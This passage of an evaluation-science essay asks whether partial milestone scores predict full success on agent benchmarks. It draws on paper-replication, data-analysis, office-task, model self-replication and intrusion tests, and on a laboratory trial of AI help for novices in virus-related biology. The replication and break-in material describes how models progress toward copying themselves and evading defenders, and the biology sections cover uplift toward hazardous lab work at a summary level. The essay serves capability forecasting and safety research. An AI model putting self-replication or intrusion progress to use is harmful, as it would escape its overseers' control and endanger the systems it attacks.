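| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first scaffold | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI o1, first scaffold | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI o1, second scaffold | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Human researchers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher overall score than o1 on the first scaffold, but o1 satisfied three times as many of the requirements for running code. Changing the scaffold then nearly doubled o1's overall score, but all of the gain came from writing more code, and o1 got no closer to reproducing a result. Someone who tracked only the overall score would have seen rapid progress even though the main obstacle to completing the task remained.

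Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version that marks only the code, without running it. For o1, scores on this version had a correlation of 0.48 with scores on the full test, so they account for only about a quarter of the variation in full-test scores.

Fast early progress within a run also did not predict continued progress. On a small set of papers, o1 outscored the human researchers in the first hours, but it mostly stopped improving after the first hour of its 36-hour run. The humans started slowly and overtook it after about a day.

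Starace and colleagues did not test a long sequence of models, so PaperBench can't show whether code-writing scores rise before result-matching scores do. Scoring newer models with the same three-way split would show this directly.

### Where chains of analysis break

*DataClawBench* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids the built-in correlation by counting milestones only on tasks that the agent got wrong. It tested eight models on 492 questions about companies, industries and government policy. The agent had to find the relevant records among about two million, which had little documentation and uncorrected errors and gaps. Experts wrote the milestones, which are the intermediate results that a correct analysis would produce, and a language model judged which ones the agent reached.

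Across all tasks, the two measures rank the eight models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest figures on both, answering 63% of questions correctly and reaching 45% of milestones on the questions it failed. GPT-5.4, run with its reasoning mode off, had the lowest, at 23% and 19%.

On the 75 hardest tasks, the correlation drops to 0.48, or 0.21 without Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro came sixth in correct answers but second in milestones, while Kimi-K2.5 came fourth in correct answers but last in milestones. Noise may explain part of this, since five models answered between 12% and 16.2% of these questions correctly, a spread of about three questions. Still, partial scores distinguished the models least well on the longest tasks, which most resemble hazardous ones.

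Most failed analyses went wrong near the start, and many missed the first milestone. Opus 4.6 tended to get further before it went wrong. Agents gave up in 46% of cases where they couldn't find a particular company or figure. When they added up or counted records incorrectly, they went on to submit a wrong answer in 69% of cases, probably because a wrong total looks much like a right one.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues also looked for the cause of failures by giving the model help, as Singer and colleagues had done with network attacks. They took 30 tasks that Qwen3.5-Plus had failed and removed errors and irrelevant sources from the data. The model then fully solved a fifth of the easy tasks and a third of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. When it also got full documentation of the data, it solved a fifth of the hard tasks, so messy data was only one of several obstacles.

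### Predicting the next model

The published tables allow a small test of forecasting. Each row below pairs a model with a later one from the same family and shows which of the earlier model's scores better predicts the later model's finish rate. For TheAgentCompany, the partial score is the share of points earned on all tasks, without the bonus for finishing. For the replication chain, it is the share of the eight milestones passed.

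| Test | Earlier and later model | Earlier partial score | Earlier finish rate | Later finish rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet | 44.8% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro | 12.6% | 3.4% | 30.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | Llama 3.1 70B, 3.3 70B | 11.3% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| TheAgentCompany | Qwen 2 72B, 2.5 72B | 7.3% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Replication chain | Claude Opus 4, 4.5 | 67.0% | 5.6% | 16.2% |
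| Replication chain | Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 | 84.1% | 16.2% | 80.6% |
| Replication chain | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Replication chain | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Replication chain | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3.6-35B | 26.5% | 0% | 12.9% |

On the four office pairs, the earlier partial score and the earlier finish rate rank the models in the same order, so both have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the later finish rate. A random ordering would do at least as well 17% of the time. On the five replication pairs, the earlier finish rate predicts slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.50 for the partial score.

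Nine pairs are far too few to establish that finish rates are the better predictor. Some pairs also share a model, and the Gemini pair skips a generation. But nothing in the table suggests that adding partial scores to finish rates would improve the prediction.

Partial scores should add the most information when the finish rate is zero and can't distinguish between models. Three of the earlier models had a finish rate of zero. GPT-5 had the highest partial score of the three, but its successor was the only successor that still never finished. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5's and GPT-5.1's scores were only four points apart.

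The gap between partial and full scores is no better at predicting full success, because it does not always narrow steadily as models improve. In the replication chain, it rose from 61 points for Opus 4 to 68 for Opus 4.5, then fell to 14 for Opus 4.6. In TheAgentCompany, it rose from 9 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 18 for 2.5 Pro, even though the finish rate rose ninefold. The gap can widen because a model has started to pass the early steps, or narrow because it has started to finish tasks.

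Partial scores may forecast full success better with more data. METR points out that continuous scores use the same runs much more efficiently than pass-or-fail scores when comparing an agent with humans. But METR also sees some reason to believe that new models often reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any cost. If so, no score from an earlier model will accurately predict when such a jump will happen.

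### From office work to hazardous tasks

The strong correlations in office and data tasks probably overstate how well partial scores would predict full success on a hazardous task. In the tax-form example, an agent can earn points for either completing the form or contacting the director without doing the other. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, checks the final state against about 27 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order. These partial scores cover every part of the job, while milestones in a break-in cover only the steps an agent reaches.

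An average over many tasks is also easier to forecast than success on a single task. Even the weakest model in TheAgentCompany finished two tasks, so its finish rate was already informative. A bottleneck that blocks one office task has little effect on an average over 175 tasks, but it can determine whether a single attack succeeds.

Success on some hazardous tasks may be more likely than results on office tasks suggest, because failures can be easier to detect. An agent whose copied model doesn't respond can see the failure and try again, so a larger budget may help it more than an agent that miscounts records and gets no sign of its error.

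Safeguards complicate the comparison for hazardous tasks, but not for office tasks. GPT-5.4 refused the replication task in 46 of 82 runs. It completed the task in 33% of the runs where it cooperated, but in only 15% of all runs. A later model could therefore score higher just by refusing less, so excluding refusals, as Air and colleagues do, is the better way to track ability.

None of these suites includes a defender, who could revoke stolen access or repair a weakness between attempts. Milestones passed in them may therefore be of little use on a defended machine. A model might even gain milestones by acting in ways that a security team would notice sooner, but being noticed matters only if the team reacts in time. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

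## A laboratory trial that measured single tasks and the whole workflow

In the network and replication tests, an AI agent does all the work itself. In biology, many researchers worry that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people in a real laboratory. It recorded progress within tasks, success on each task and success on a core set of tasks, so the results can show whether any help with individual steps or tasks also helped people complete the whole workflow.

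### How the trial worked

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group, which could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

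The five tasks together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the researchers used only low-risk materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to choose their own methods and materials. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was success on all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. This is closer to passing every subtask than to end-to-end success, because participants never joined the tasks into one continuous project and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

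### Results for tasks and for the core set

The last column divides the AI group's success rate by the internet group's, with the 95% interval in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The single-task percentages come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| | AI group | Internet group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
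| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but only 4 of its members completed the core set, compared with 5 in the internet group. Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days).

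Each task after the first also had a milestone.

| Milestone in | AI group | Internet group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 75% | 65% | 1.17 (0.95–1.46) |
| Assembling DNA | 29% | 24% | 1.21 (0.71–2.06) |
| Producing a virus | 13.0% | 13.2% | 0.99 (0.44–2.19) |
| Measuring RNA | 18% | 9% | 1.97 (0.87–4.55) |

Hong and colleagues then divided these four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them, and the only exception was the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 steps, also with one exception.)

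The AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four, so a few persistent people can raise a group's count at every step. The result also depends on which steps are counted, and the 22 don't include the virus milestone, where the AI group was very slightly behind.

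A better summary is the probability that AI helped people get further on each task, which the researchers estimated at 81% to 96%. A modest benefit is therefore likely, but the lowest estimate still leaves a 19% chance of no benefit on that task.

### Help that missed the hardest tasks

One explanation for the results is that AI helped mainly where people needed it least. The largest gain in percentage points was in growing cells, the easiest core task. In the AI group 53 people succeeded at it, compared with 42 in the internet group, but the 11 extra successes didn't lead to any more completions of the core set. In the internet group, 37 of the 71 people who failed to complete the core set had succeeded at growing cells.

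Assembling DNA was a much bigger obstacle, and AI did not raise the success rate, though it seemed to get more people close. In the AI group, 22 people passed the milestone and 12 finished the task, compared with 18 and 14 in the internet group. This difference could easily be luck, but it would also be expected if AI helped weaker participants reach the milestone but not finish the task.

Producing a virus was about as hard, and the AI group did better at it, with 14 successes against 9 in the internet group. But only 4 of those 14 people had also assembled the DNA, compared with 5 of the 9. Extra successes on one hard task do not raise the number of people who complete the core set if they come from people who fail the other hard task.

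The virus task also shows that a milestone can be an inaccurate measure of progress. In the AI group, 14 people completed the task but only 10 passed its milestone, so at least four completed the task without passing the milestone. This may be because the researchers lowered the standard for success after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group.

### A real benefit too small to detect

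AI may instead have helped with the core set, but by too little for a trial of this size to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists. Power depends heavily on how often people succeed, because four or five successes in a group are too few for a precise estimate.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core set, which would have given 90% power. They were nearly right about growing cells without AI, assuming that 53% of participants would succeed when 55% did. But they assumed that 58.5% would assemble DNA and 42% would produce a virus, and only 18% and 12% did. With so few completions, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12% of participants. By a standard formula, detecting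 an effect of that size with 90% power would require about 440 people in each group.

The intervals rule out a large gain in percentage points but not a large ratio. The true difference could lie between 9.9 points in the internet group's favour and 6.9 points in the AI group's. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters and experts predicted the outcome, and their median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The trial rules out that 15-point gain but not the implied ratio of 2.25, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. The ratio matters more for estimating how many untrained people could do this work, since doubling even a small share of a large population doubles the number of people.

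A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core set, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The observed ratio was only 0.79, but the model adjusted it upward using results from the other tasks. This adjustment is reasonable if AI has similar effects on different tasks, but much less so if AI helps with easy tasks and not with the hardest one. Confirming a ratio of 1.32 directly would take about 2,700 people per group.

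### Chance

Luck could also explain the pattern. If two more people in the AI group had completed the core set, that group would have been ahead. The gain in growing cells could be luck too. If AI had no effect on any of the four main tasks and the results were independent, at least one task would still show a result that favorable about one time in five. When Hong and colleagues counted only people who attended regularly, the gain was statistically significant (80% against 62.5%), but they did not adjust for testing several tasks.

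People who used AI more also did no better at growing cells. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because people may use AI more when they are struggling.

The three explanations are compatible. Most plausibly, AI helped modestly with many steps and little or not at all with assembling DNA, and chance determined which group had one more person complete the core set. The trial therefore supports caution about assuming that gains on single steps carry over to the whole workflow, but it doesn't show that those gains had no effect on the workflow.

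### Whether hands-on skill was the bottleneck

Many biologists expect untrained people to fail because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing or watching. Consistent with this view, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show technique better than text does. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, so untrained people can acquire the hands-on skill needed for at least one stage of the work.

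*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the AI group's notebooks and chat logs, suggests that much of the difficulty in assembling DNA came before the hands-on work. The original step count had made hands-on work look like the main obstacle, because 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) finished.

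However, the step count counted the 56 as having chosen correctly, even though many of them had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another 4 used the wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%.

People could make these choices at a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about them. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have finished this task. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even then, at most 18% could have completed the core set unless more people had also produced a virus.

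A future trial could separate the two obstacles with something like a prepared-state test. It would give some participants the correct materials and method for assembling DNA and leave only the hands-on work.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that relying on inexperience is a poor security strategy in any case, because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this argument. It found that novices can learn some of these skills in weeks, but very few learned all the core ones in eight weeks.

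### Why this differs from the cyber cases

Unlike a cyber range, which tests the model itself, this trial measured what people could do with a model's help. A person may ask a poor question, miss an error in the answer or ignore good advice. For example, about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have used photographs to help find problems. A model can therefore improve a lot without its users' results improving as much, and users can get better results from the same model as they learn to use it.

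A cyber agent can retry a failed command within seconds, but a person in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed. This delay limits how far repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate.

The trial covers essentially one generation of models, which is its main limitation for forecasting. Participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in the later weeks, but the researchers did not compare results by model. The trial shows what access to AI changed in mid-2025, but it can't show whether step scores rise before full completions do, so it counts as neither a useful warning nor a false alarm.

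Repeating the trial for every model would be difficult. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes that it cost $1.9 million and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The results came out about six months after the last session. Righetti proposes running such trials every six months to check the cheaper tests that developers use for each model.

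### Tests with later models

No repeat of the trial with later models appears to have been published, so nobody knows whether the gains on single steps have led to gains on the whole workflow. The available follow-ups mostly test knowledge, planning or data analysis.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. This is the most relevant follow-up because it concerns advice on the task where AI had failed to improve performance. If novices follow the better advice, more of them should start the hands-on part with a workable plan. The finding covers only the advice, and the researchers say future trials might show a greater benefit.

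Other results suggest that AI helps more at the computer than in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. That figure can't be compared directly with the trial's ratios because the tasks differ too much. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

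Developers have begun testing models on laboratory work more directly. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments, and reports that GPT-6 Astra does better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. These are subtasks that don't require carrying out the experiment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. This test is closer to a whole task, but it is simulated, so it leaves out the physical work. Such tests could predict full success better if automated laboratories take over the physical work from people.

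After learning the trial's results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that if the trial were repeated, 7% of the AI group would complete the core set in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Another trial of the same size would probably fail to detect even the larger change. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, a true rate of 11% with AI would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in four.
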